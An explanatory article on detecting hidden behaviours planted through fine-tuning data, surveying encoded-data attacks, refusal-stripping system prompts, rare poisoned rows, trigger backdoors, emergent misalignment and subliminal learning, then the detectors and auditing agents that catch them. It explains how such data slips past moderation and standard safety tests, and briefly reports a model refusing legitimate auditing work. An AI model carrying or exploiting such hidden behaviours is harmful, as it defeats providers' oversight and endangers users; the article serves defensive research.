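# Detecting hidden behaviours inserted through fine-tuning data that a provider cannot read

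## What the provider sees and how training data can conceal what it teaches

Fine-tuning means further training an existing language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Businesses use it to make a general model write in a house style, keep to an output format or answer well in a specialist field such as protein research. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all offered it as a service in which the customer sends the examples and the company (the provider) trains the model and runs the fine-tuned version.

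The provider can read the training examples but cannot always tell from them what a model will learn. A customer can therefore use fine-tuning to teach a model a hidden behaviour, which is one that does not appear in ordinary use or standard tests. To find such behaviours, researchers inspect the training data, question the model, examine the numbers it computes internally, or ask it to describe what it has learned.

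### The fine-tuning service

The customer first uploads a file of training examples, called rows, each usually a prompt with the response that the model should learn to give. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) describes the format OpenAI used: a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), a user's message and the target response. The customer may also choose some training settings, though for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 the only choice was the number of passes over the data. The provider trains the model on its own machines and gives the customer a new address for sending prompts to it. The customer never receives the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

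Training changes the weights so that the target responses become more probable. Write θ for the original weights and Δθ for the change, and let row i contain a system prompt sᵢ, a user message uᵢ and a target response aᵢ. Fine-tuning then looks for the Δθ that minimises

−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Each term in the sum depends on the prompt in its own row, and no term covers prompts outside the file. The model's behaviour on those other prompts is therefore a side effect of fitting the ones in the file, which causes most of the difficulty in detecting hidden behaviours.

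Fine-tuning often leaves the main weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It freezes a weight matrix W₀, and the model instead uses W = W₀ + (α/r)BA, where B and A are thin trained matrices, r (the rank) is their narrow dimension and α sets the strength of the update (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, against 16.8 million in the matrix. This is consistent with *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), which puts the trained share at typically under 1% of a model's parameters. OpenAI does not publish the details of its procedure, as Nief and colleagues note, so outsiders cannot say whether its service uses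 LoRA.

Before release, the provider has the dataset, the original model (before the customer's fine-tuning) and the fine-tuned model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) give their defender the same three things in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. After release, the provider can also watch the customer's prompts and the model's replies. The original model is useful as a baseline. Egler and colleagues assume it is harmless, which narrows the question from whether the fine-tuned model is dangerous to what the dataset changed.

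*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways to monitor a fine-tuned model's traffic. The provider can use an unmodified model, which the customer has had no chance to influence but which may not understand what the fine-tuned model has learned to read. It can also use the fine-tuned model itself, which does understand, but the customer's data may have impaired its judgement. The paper describes a simpler, earlier check as the usual safeguard, in which the provider runs classifiers over the uploaded file and rejects it if they flag too much. This check also has a drawback, as Qi and colleagues point out, because customers may not want anyone to inspect private or proprietary data.

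The provider has no record of the customer's intentions and does not know what the customer will ask the model, or in what form.

### Deliberate, poisoned and accidental cases

A customer who deliberately hides a behaviour knows how to trigger it. Egler et al. and Youstra et al. both assume this adversary, who uploads a dataset, receives a fine-tuned model and queries it for help that the original model would refuse. Because the same person designs the data and uses the model, the behaviour can depend on a private convention that nobody else would find by chance.

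In other cases the customer is the victim. Companies assemble training data from public collections, contractors and the outputs of other models, and someone along that chain can plant rows in it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft's security teams, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of partly trained models can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine. Such a customer wants the provider to find the fault and has good reason to cooperate, but knows no more than the provider about what to look for.

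Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety when nobody intends harm. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, had GPT-4 score every reply from 1 to 5, and counted the share that received a 5, the most harmful score. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. For Llama-2, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. (The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.) Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training as it learns new material, or that practice at being helpful may make it less likely to refuse.

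Later papers disagree about how large the effect is. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss of safety from ordinary harmless data was comparatively modest. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks and concluded that well-meaning customers are likely to produce harmful models by accident. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, increased the damage. It generally improved accuracy on the task too, so a customer has an innocent reason to choose the riskier setting. Zhang and colleagues suspect that earlier, more reassuring studies used models with stronger initial safety and gentler settings.

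Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, got mixed results when they trained four small open models on five harmless datasets. Only the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, became more harmful on average. The two models with about 8 billion parameters ended roughly as safe as they had started, and Qwen-3-4B became safer. Some of the apparent harm was measurement error, because models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered safety questions with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

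So accidental loss of safety does occur, but its measured size varies with the model, setting and judge. This complicates testing a detector, because harmless customers are the comparison group and some of their models really have become less safe. A detector that flags one of those models is not clearly wrong.

### What a reader of the data would see

Training data is concealed when an ordinary reading of its rows does not reveal the harmful behaviour it teaches. Egler and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train models on eight datasets from the attack literature. The datasets had little in common except that basic content moderation was not enough to detect them.

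The most literal case is encoded data, whose harmful content is written in a code that the model learns during fine-tuning. Some codes look like scrambled text, so a reader can at least see that something is odd, while others pass for ordinary English. The fine-tuned model still refuses harmful questions in plain words, but if the customer asks them in the code, it answers in the code. Danny Halawi and colleagues demonstrated this kind of covert fine-tuning on GPT-4 in 2024, and Youstra and colleagues built the CIFR benchmark to compare defences against it.

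A dataset can do harm even if it contains no secret content. Every row pairs a harmless request with a harmless answer, but the model learns from something the rows share, such as an unusual system prompt or a fixed manner of replying. To a reader, this shared feature looks like a customer's slightly unusual preference. After training, the model stops refusing harmful requests that come in the same setting. Qi and colleagues tested a dataset of this sort with several moderation systems and with GPT-4 as a judge, and none of them flagged it. A better filter would not obviously help if it still judged one row at a time, because each row is harmless on its own.

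Sometimes the harmful rows are easy to recognise but very rare. If a share p of the rows is harmful and a reader samples n rows at random, the chance of seeing none is about (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes roughly 3/p rows. A model can still learn harmful behaviour from such a file. Egler and colleagues included a model of this kind in their test set only after confirming that it gave harmful answers. Reading every row solves the sampling problem, but the file can still pass if the provider rejects only files that contain a lot of flagged material.

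A trigger is a feature of the prompt, such as a word, phrase or date, that switches the behaviour on. Someone reading the training data sees the feature in some rows and not in others, and may take it for noise or a formatting quirk. Models trained this way are called backdoored models or sleeper agents. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, and notes that such models "behave normally under almost all conditions". Later safety training may not remove the behaviour, and Microsoft recounts Anthropic's finding that a range of such methods failed to do so.

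Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on data with a narrow, visible flaw makes a model misbehave in many other ways. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security holes. A reader of the data would see careless code, but the resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) restates the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The lower figure better indicates how often the behaviour occurs on questions that were not selected to show it. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely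 disappeared, so the code alone cannot be the cause.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) define the effect more strictly. They count only an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes on prompts, and in content, outside the field of the training data, and that does not come from a loss of ability. A model that learns bad medical advice and then gives more of it does not qualify. They trained eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost none of the effect. Two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in what they did wrong, so an auditor who finds careless code in a dataset still has to work out which misbehaviour to look for.

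Researchers still dispute why narrow training data causes broad misalignment. One explanation is that the original model already contains something like a bad character, which the narrow data strengthens. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports evidence for this from activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Removing a small set of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced up to 45.4% misalignment. Other researchers, according to Domingues and colleagues, point to the intent that the data implies or to properties of the training process, and nobody has yet tested the explanations against each other on the same data.

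In subliminal learning, fine-tuning data passes on a trait without containing any readable sign of it. Nief and colleagues describe the standard experiment, in which a "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues sequences of random numbers. The experimenters discard every reply containing anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student may then name the cat as its favourite animal and mention cats in its replies. Egler and colleagues tried this with a misaligned teacher. They consider it a less likely attack on a fine-tuning service because the attacker may need a misaligned model of the same architecture as the provider's.

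Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. In their experiments on small open models, it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. At the rank where the effect peaked, a student trained under one system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its replies under that prompt and in 12.9% with no system prompt, against a baseline of 8.9%. These results offer a provider only limited reassurance, because the effect's discoverers found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, whose training method is not public. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Phantom Transfer*, that a related kind of hidden preference passed between different model families and survived every data-level defence they tried.

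### Why a standard safety test passes such a model

As a precaution, the provider can test the fine-tuned model before releasing it. A standard safety test uses a fixed list of harmful requests, written in plain language, and counts how often the model complies. A typical list is the 330 requests from Qi and colleagues, which Egler and colleagues also use.

Qi and colleagues measured how a model with a trigger would score on such a test. The original GPT-3.5 Turbo gave replies graded most harmful to 1.8% of the requests. A version with openly harmful training scored 91.8%, which a provider would easily notice. The version with a trigger scored 4.2% on the plain requests, close to the original, and 63.3% when the trigger was added to them. In one of the accidental cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 31.8% under the same judge after harmless Alpaca training, so a provider relying on this test would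 hold back the innocent customer's model and release the sabotaged one.

The training objective explains most of this. Fine-tuning trains the model to give the responses in the file to the prompts in the file. A model that has learned to respond badly when a prompt has a certain feature can fit the data without changing how it treats prompts that lack the feature, and the standard list contains only prompts of the second kind. Adding questions to the list helps little if they lack the feature too.

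The tester needs to elicit the behaviour, which means prompting the model in a way that makes it appear. The prompt has to be a question in the same code if the training data was encoded, or include the trigger if the model has a backdoor. Egler and colleagues found that many of their harmful models looked relatively safe under direct questioning but were severely misaligned when the prompts imitated the attack. The dataset is the natural place to look for the right form of prompt, and their auditing agent, a language model with tools for investigating another model, searches it for this.

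A hidden condition can arise without anyone designing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, which other researchers had proposed as a cure for emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose above 20% when a system prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled the coding data. In another experiment, they mixed harmless recipes with poisonous ones that all involved fish. The resulting model behaved well on general questions but gave some misaligned answers, up to 8.7% on one question, when the same questions had a fishing or maritime theme. It did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness, so a routine quality check would not have raised suspicion.

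Poisoned rows that slip into a real training set are nearly always mixed with good ones, so the usual result may be a model that misbehaves only in a narrow context. Neither the provider nor the customer can say in advance what that context is.

### How to score a detector

Most detectors produce a score, for instance a risk rating from 0 to 10 for each fine-tuning job. Someone then has to choose a threshold, and the provider treats every job that scores at or above it as harmful. Two rates describe what happens next:

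detection rate = harmful jobs that the method flags ÷ all harmful jobs

false-alarm rate = harmless jobs that the method flags ÷ all harmless jobs

Papers usually call the share of harmful jobs that a detector flags the true positive rate, and the share of harmless jobs that it flags the false positive rate. In an invented example, a detector scores nine jobs. The four harmful ones score 9, 8, 5 and 3, and the five harmless ones score 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0.

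| Threshold | Harmful jobs at or above it | Detection rate | Harmless jobs at or above it | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 5 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

A lower threshold catches more harmful jobs but also flags more innocent customers, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. The example is also too small to show that the false-alarm rate is low. With five harmless jobs, the rate can only change in steps of 20 percentage points, and observing a rate of 1% requires at least a hundred harmless jobs.

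AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The example has 4 harmful and 5 harmless jobs, which make 20 pairs. The harmful jobs that scored 9 and 8 each rank above all five harmless jobs, the one that scored 5 ranks above four, and the one that scored 3 ranks above three. The harmful job therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.85.

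Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ in what matters most to a provider. Suppose a second detector scores the harmful jobs 10, 7, 6 and 5 and the harmless ones 9, 3, 2, 1 and 0. It also ranks the harmful job higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so its AUROC is again 0.85. But one harmless job scores 9, so a provider that accepts no false alarms has to set the threshold at 10. The second detector then catches one of the four harmful jobs, while the first caught two.

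## Inspecting the training data

The provider's first chance to catch a hidden behaviour is before training, when it has only the customer's file and the original model. Some checks examine one row at a time and need almost no computing. Others search for patterns across the whole file, and the most demanding of these need about as much computing as fine-tuning.

### Moderation and tests for unusual text

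The check that takes the least compute is to run a moderation classifier on every row. The classifier is a small language model that scores text for each category of harm, and the provider counts the rows that score too high. This works well on openly harmful rows.

Egler and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation classifier over the datasets behind their eight harmful models, and in most of them it flagged no rows. The two datasets with the most flagged rows both reused material from HelpSteer, a public collection of helpful answers that also served as one of the harmless cases. The classifier flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, so a random sample of 20 rows would contain a flagged one about 90% of the time. One flagged row was a passage about people's fear of death. In the dataset that mixed a few harmful rows with many ordinary ones, none of the flagged rows was harmful. A provider that rejected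 datasets with many flagged rows would have rejected HelpSteer and accepted most of the attacks. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, the same classifier caught practically none of the encoded harmful prompts.

Another inexpensive check looks for unusual text, whatever its subject. A word-frequency test compares how often each word occurs in the file and in a reference collection, and flags rows containing words that are far too common. A perplexity test uses the original model as the reference. If a response consists of T tokens (words or pieces of words) a₁ to a_T, its perplexity is

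exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(aₜ | all earlier text))

A perplexity of 1 means that the model assigned a probability of 1 to every token in the text. A perplexity of 50 means that it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

Both tests can pick out scrambled text and strange trigger strings, but they miss triggers made of common words and fluent rows whose meaning is harmful. They also flag innocent customers. Egler and colleagues' harmless cases include a dataset in Kashmiri and one about proteins and disease, and either would look odd beside ordinary English conversation. An unusual row therefore needs a reader who can work out why it is unusual.

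### Reading rows with a language model

Given a description of what to look for, a strong language model can assess one or more rows and return a verdict with reasons. It can recognise a system prompt that seems designed to stop a model refusing, or a string that appears only in rows with bad code. However, the rows alone are often not enough for a confident verdict. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent caught only 23.1% of harmful fine-tuning jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate when it could only view the rows.

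Reading the data costs more than running moderation on it, so a provider may read only a sample. If 1% of rows are harmful, a random sample of 20 rows has an 18% chance of containing at least one harmful row, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. If 0.1% are harmful, the chances fall to 2% and 26%.

These figures assume that the reader recognises every harmful row in the sample. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of catching at least one in 300 rows falls from 95% to 78%. Larger samples also produce more false alarms. A reader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless rows will flag at least one row in 95% of 300-row samples from a harmless file, so the provider cannot sensibly reject a customer over a single flag.

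Summaries make it affordable to cover the whole file. In Egler and colleagues' version, a small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku) takes notes on the rows in chunks of 100 by default, copying out in full any that look suspicious. A second copy of the model condenses the notes from all the chunks into one assessment. The auditing agent receives both, so it can reuse the suspicious rows when it questions the fine-tuned model. This method helped the agent find the rare harmful rows that it otherwise tended to miss.

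The method still depends on the small model detecting the pattern in the first pass. If a pattern appears once or twice per chunk, or consists entirely of rows that look harmless, the model may not record it in the notes, and the second pass cannot recover it.

The capability of the model reading the data matters most when the data is encoded. When Danny Halawi and colleagues tested a monitoring model on encoded conversations in 2024, it labelled 91.1% of them "unclear", so a provider would at least have known that something was odd. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could decode samples of the same kinds and recognise them as harmful. In one of Egler and colleagues' audits, Claude Sonnet 4 worked out a simple code after viewing three rows. It had more trouble with a code that resembles ordinary English, because it had to track word order over long passages.

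There is reason to expect a capable model reading the file to work out the code, because the file must contain enough information to teach the code to the fine-tuned model. A code that is too hard for the reader may also be too hard for the other model to learn in training. The CIFR benchmark leaves out two codes that were more secure because the model fine-tuned for it, Llama-3.1-70B, could not produce harmful answers in them. But training adjusts a model's weights over thousands of rows, while a reader has only the rows that fit in its prompt, so a model may be able to learn a code that a reader cannot work out. The CIFR paper predicts that future models will learn harder codes.

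### How much one row can reveal

A reader that judges each row separately can miss a harmful file, even if it judges every row correctly. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that a file can teach harmful behaviour even when every request and response follows the provider's rules and the original model could have given each response with reasonably high probability. Moderation finds no violation in such rows, and a perplexity test finds nothing unusual.

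One measure of the evidence a row provides for concealment is the ratio of its probability in a file that conceals something to its probability in an ordinary file. Suppose the original model words a certain kind of answer in two ways, equally often. Each wording then makes up half of an ordinary file. It may also make up half of a file that trains a hidden behaviour, if that behaviour is encoded only in how the wordings are arranged across rows. For a reader who does not know the arrangement, each wording is equally probable in both files, so the ratio is 1 and the row provides no evidence either way.

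A pattern across rows can still reveal that the file contains a hidden behaviour, as an example with coin flips shows. Suppose someone turns over a playing card before each flip, and an observer suspects that the coin lands heads on red cards and tails on black ones. A fair coin would match this rule half the time, so each match doubles the odds in favour of the rule, which is one bit of evidence. Ten matches in a row multiply the odds by 1,024.

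An observer with no particular rule in mind has to try many. A fair coin fits any given rule for n flips with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a search over 2ᵐ rules turns up, on average,

2ᵐ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ

rules that fit by luck. For about a million rules, m is 20. After 20 flips, one rule will fit by luck on average, and the observer has learned nothing from finding it. After 30 flips, the expected number falls to about one in a thousand. The observer therefore needs more than m flips, and about seven extra keep the risk of a lucky fit below 1%. A coin that follows the rule only three times in four gives about 0.19 bits per flip, so gathering 20 bits takes roughly 106 flips.

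By this arithmetic, a file of a thousand rows contains ample evidence of a simple rule. But the provider can find the rule only by testing for it, and the rule may depend on the meaning of the prompts, which a program cannot easily list and count.

The limit depends on two conditions that Davies and colleagues consider realistic. The provider allows some harmless requests that include harmful text, and the original model's answers vary in natural ways that recur across many questions. The experiments used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and covered only multiple-choice questions. More importantly, the argument applies only to detectors that examine rows one at a time. Davies and colleagues expect tests that examine many rows together to be difficult, partly because training files can be very large, but they do not prove such tests impossible.

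A provider could have the original model answer the prompts in the customer's file and compare those answers, as a group, with the customer's responses. But an honest customer's responses would differ too, since people usually pay for fine-tuning to get answers that the original model does not give. A difference between the groups is therefore a reason to look further, and only weak evidence of harm.

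### Predicting the effect of unreadable data

Subliminal learning is harder to detect by reading the data than any code is. The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes the probability the teacher assigns to each number, but a reader can't tell from the rows which changes correspond to cats. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) cites an earlier finding that models could not identify the trait even with hundreds or thousands of such rows in their prompt. Draganov and colleagues gave model judges full descriptions of two kinds of concealment. The judges removed every row of the kind that Davies and colleagues describe, but at most 5.8% of the rows that carried an unreadable preference.

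The file still differs from an ordinary one, because training on it changes the model. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the numbers affected the outcome much more than the seed used in training. The strength of the effect therefore seems to be largely a property of the file, and in 2026 several groups tried to measure it directly.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict a file's effect without training on it. Their method runs the original model on each row, records the activations at the last token and averages them over the file. It then adds a multiple of this average to the model's activations while the model answers test questions, such as which animal it likes best. If the answers shift towards pandas, the method predicts that training would have the same effect. Keyword searches and GPT-4o, reading the same rows,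 found nothing. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as the share of answers that named the target:

| Target | Original model | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction for three of the four targets, but the size was far off for Reagan, and the prediction for New York was badly wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, which a provider could not identify without already knowing the answer. The files contained no ordinary rows to dilute the signal, and a provider would have to think of asking about pandas. The method did worse on safety. It predicted the largest rises in unsafe answers for the two instruction-following datasets, but fine-tuning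 on the two code datasets produced larger rises. Its main advantage is speed. On the panda data, it took 449 seconds of computing, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning.

Hadley and Gultepe's results cast more doubt on averaged activations. They compared the original model's average activations on 512 rows of trait-carrying numbers and 512 rows of control numbers, and found no sign of the teacher's preferred animal. The gradients, or the changes that training on the rows would make, did point towards the trait, but they could recognise it only because they already had the vector used to give the teacher that preference. The two papers used different data and tests, so it is still unclear whether activations carry a usable signal.

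Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, offer the most promising test so far, because its output is a sentence that a person can read. Their method, SALVE, leaves the weights θ alone and looks for a system prompt s that has the same effect as fine-tuning, by minimising

−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | s, uᵢ; θ)

where uᵢ and aᵢ are again the user's message and the response in row i. If the teacher was the same model with a system prompt about loving cats, then no other prompt should, in theory, fit its responses better. The average loss equals a constant plus a measure of how far the replies under s differ from the teacher's, and that measure is zero only if the two prompts lead to the same replies.

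Searching directly over all possible sentences is impractical, so SALVE first replaces the system prompt with 128 trainable vectors and adjusts them until the model predicts the responses well. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words. The answer is often generic, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time, scoring many candidates on 256 training rows and keeping the best four at each step.

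SALVE recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number data from teacher models that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini propose prompts after seeing sample rows and the scores of its earlier attempts, and it named the animal in none of 20 runs. When the numbers instead followed a visible rule about which digits to use, GPT-5.4-mini found the rule in all five runs.

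SALVE also worked on mixed files. As Hu and colleagues replaced trait-carrying rows with unrelated numbers, it stopped naming the animal at about the point where training on the file stopped changing the student's preference. It was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a vector added to its activations rather than from a prompt, naming the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36 runs, one of its candidate prompts contained the animal, but it selected a different prompt that fitted the numbers better.

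Results were similar for more worrying traits. Hu and colleagues selected subsets of real preference data (pairs of a better and a worse response) that made models flattering or malicious, although the pairs looked unrelated to either trait. A second language model then read each recovered prompt and predicted how training would change the model. On average, its predictions were right 62% of the time for flattery and 74% for malice, but almost never for prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs. The highest score among these controls, 40% for flattery, came from a run that had recovered an empty prompt, so the second model evidently sometimes predicts flattery without any evidence.

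The search may also work on encoded data. For each of the four codes and two models that Hu and colleagues tried, at least one of four runs recovered a prompt that called for or mentioned harm. However, the search had to start from a model that had already learned the code. When it started from the original model, it produced generic prompts in all but one case. A provider would therefore have to do some of the training before running this test.

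A recovered prompt does not prove that the fine-tuned model will misbehave. SALVE found the teacher's preference even in files that barely changed the Llama models trained on them. The prompts it recovers can include invented details, and a single prompt may describe only the most obvious effect of a large file. Hu and colleagues studied only datasets they had built to carry a trait, with random data as controls, so the false-alarm rate on real customers' files is unknown.

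Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, take several datasets from the same teacher and look for what they have in common. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on each one and record the change in its weights, Δⱼ. The teacher's trait should add nearly the same change every time, while the changes that teach useful skills should vary from task to task. The method, STIFLE, estimates the direction of the trait as

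û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change and S is the matrix of variances and covariances across the datasets. In effect, it divides each average by its variance. Suppose that four datasets move the weights by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 along the trait direction and by 2, 6, 1 and 7 along an unrelated skill direction. The skill has the larger average, 4 against 1. But its variance is 6.5, against 0.005 for the trait, so the division gives 0.6 for the skill and 200 for the trait.

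To find out what the direction means, the researcher amplifies it in the model and reads the replies. In Egan and colleagues' tests on animal preferences, the model then brought up the animal in reply to unrelated prompts. However, STIFLE always returns some direction, whether or not the teacher had a trait. It also fails if some datasets pass on the trait more strongly than others, or if the tasks require the trait. Egan and colleagues regard uneven transfer as mostly harmless, because such a trait would not appear reliably in the student. That is too optimistic for hidden behaviours, which can do damage in one narrow context, as the fish-recipe experiment of Dubiński, Betley and colleagues suggests. STIFLE also needs several datasets from one teacher, but a customer of a fine-tuning service may upload a single file, and the provider may not know which model, if any, wrote it.

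## Auditing agents that read the data and test the model

If a provider finds something suspicious in a customer's fine-tuning data, it can test the model after training. For example, an odd system prompt may just be the customer's house style, or it may stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Sending the fine-tuned model some harmful requests under that prompt will usually show which, but doing this by hand for every job would take a large staff. Egler and colleagues used an auditing agent that reads the data, questions the model and returns a risk score before the model is deployed.

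### The agent and its tools

The agent is Claude Sonnet 4 with a prompt and a set of tools, and no extra training. The prompt describes the job in general terms and names no particular attack, because Egler and colleagues wanted the agent to handle new ones. They did not use Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to work with coded text or chemical, biological and nuclear subjects. Other providers may have the same problem, since an auditor has to write harmful requests and read the replies.

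One of the agent's tools returns a single row of the fine-tuning data, and another has a cheaper model summarise the whole file. A third sends the same system prompt and question to the original model and the fine-tuned one and returns both replies, so the agent can see what training changed. It allows only one question per conversation. The agent can also run Python code, mostly to encode questions and decode replies.

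The remaining tools measure how often a model gives harmful answers. The standard benchmark uses the same 330 harmful requests as Qi and colleagues, and another model judges the replies. In the adapted version, the agent chooses the system prompt and writes a short program that changes every request before it reaches the model, such as by adding a suspected trigger. A second program can translate the replies into plain English for the judge. Because a single harmful reply could be a fluke, the adapted benchmark measures how often such replies occur over hundreds of requests.

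The agent may use the tools in any order and any number of times. When it has enough evidence, it writes a report with a score from 0 (no risk) to 10. In the prompt, 5 and 6 mean concerning replies in particular contexts, while 9 and 10 mean severe, systematic failures across several areas. When the agent could only view rows and query the model, an average audit took about 24 turns and several minutes, and cost about $1, compared with $120 for the average fine-tuning job in the experiment.

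### From a suspicion to a test

One of the harmful datasets had a few bad rows hidden among many ordinary ones from HelpSteer. In one audit, the summaries picked out the bad rows, which had a system prompt demanding total obedience. The agent suspected that the model had learned to obey any request, however harmful, when given that prompt.

The agent ran the adapted benchmark with the suspicious prompt, and 51.0% of the fine-tuned model's replies were harmful, compared with 2.3% with an ordinary prompt. A prompt demanding obedience might make any model less careful, so the agent also tested the original model with the suspicious prompt. Only 5.3% of its replies were harmful. Most of the effect therefore had to come from the training, and the agent scored the job 9.

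Similar comparisons exposed other attacks. A model with a trigger gave harmful responses 40.3% of the time with the trigger and 6.3% without it. One of the models trained on encoded data gave harmful responses 48.7% of the time when the agent wrote its requests in the code, although it still refused plain requests. The provider can check such figures by repeating the tests, so it does not have to rely on the agent's opinion.

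### What the agent caught

Egler and colleagues trained 13 models through OpenAI's service, eight on harmful datasets and five on harmless ones. Of the harmful datasets, two relied on an unusual system prompt, two used encoded text, and one had only a few harmful rows. Two others contained insecure code, one of them with a trigger, and one contained number sequences generated by a misaligned teacher model. The harmless datasets were Alpaca, HelpSteer, protein data, Kashmiri text, and insecure code presented as teaching material.

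For each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times from scratch, which makes 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows the detection rate when the provider accepts false alarms in 0%, 1% or 5% of the audits of harmless models.

| Tools | 0% false alarms | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model queries only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
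| Rows only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Rows and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Rows, queries, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Rows, queries, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Rows, queries, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Rows, queries, adapted benchmark, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same four and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |
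| Rows and queries, ten audits combined | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 0.843 |

With model queries alone, the agent did little better than guessing because it did not know which prompt, code or trigger to try. It did much better with the rows alone. With every tool and a threshold of 9, the agent flagged 90 of the 160 audits of harmful models and one of the 100 audits of harmless ones. The main result is therefore a 56.2% detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

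With all the tools, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. Subliminal learning was the hardest to catch. When the agent flagged a model trained this way, it was often because it had noticed prompts that demanded only numbers, suspected that the wording was a way to get around refusals, and got harmful replies by using it. In one audit, 4.3% of the model's replies on the standard benchmark were harmful, compared with 5.3% for the original model, and the agent gave it a final score of 6.

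The agent also had trouble with the code that resembles ordinary English, and with the rare bad rows when it didn't have the summaries. The model with a trigger received some of the highest average scores, and Egler and colleagues suggest that Claude's training data probably included material about sleeper agents. If so, the agent may do worse on attacks that nobody has written about.

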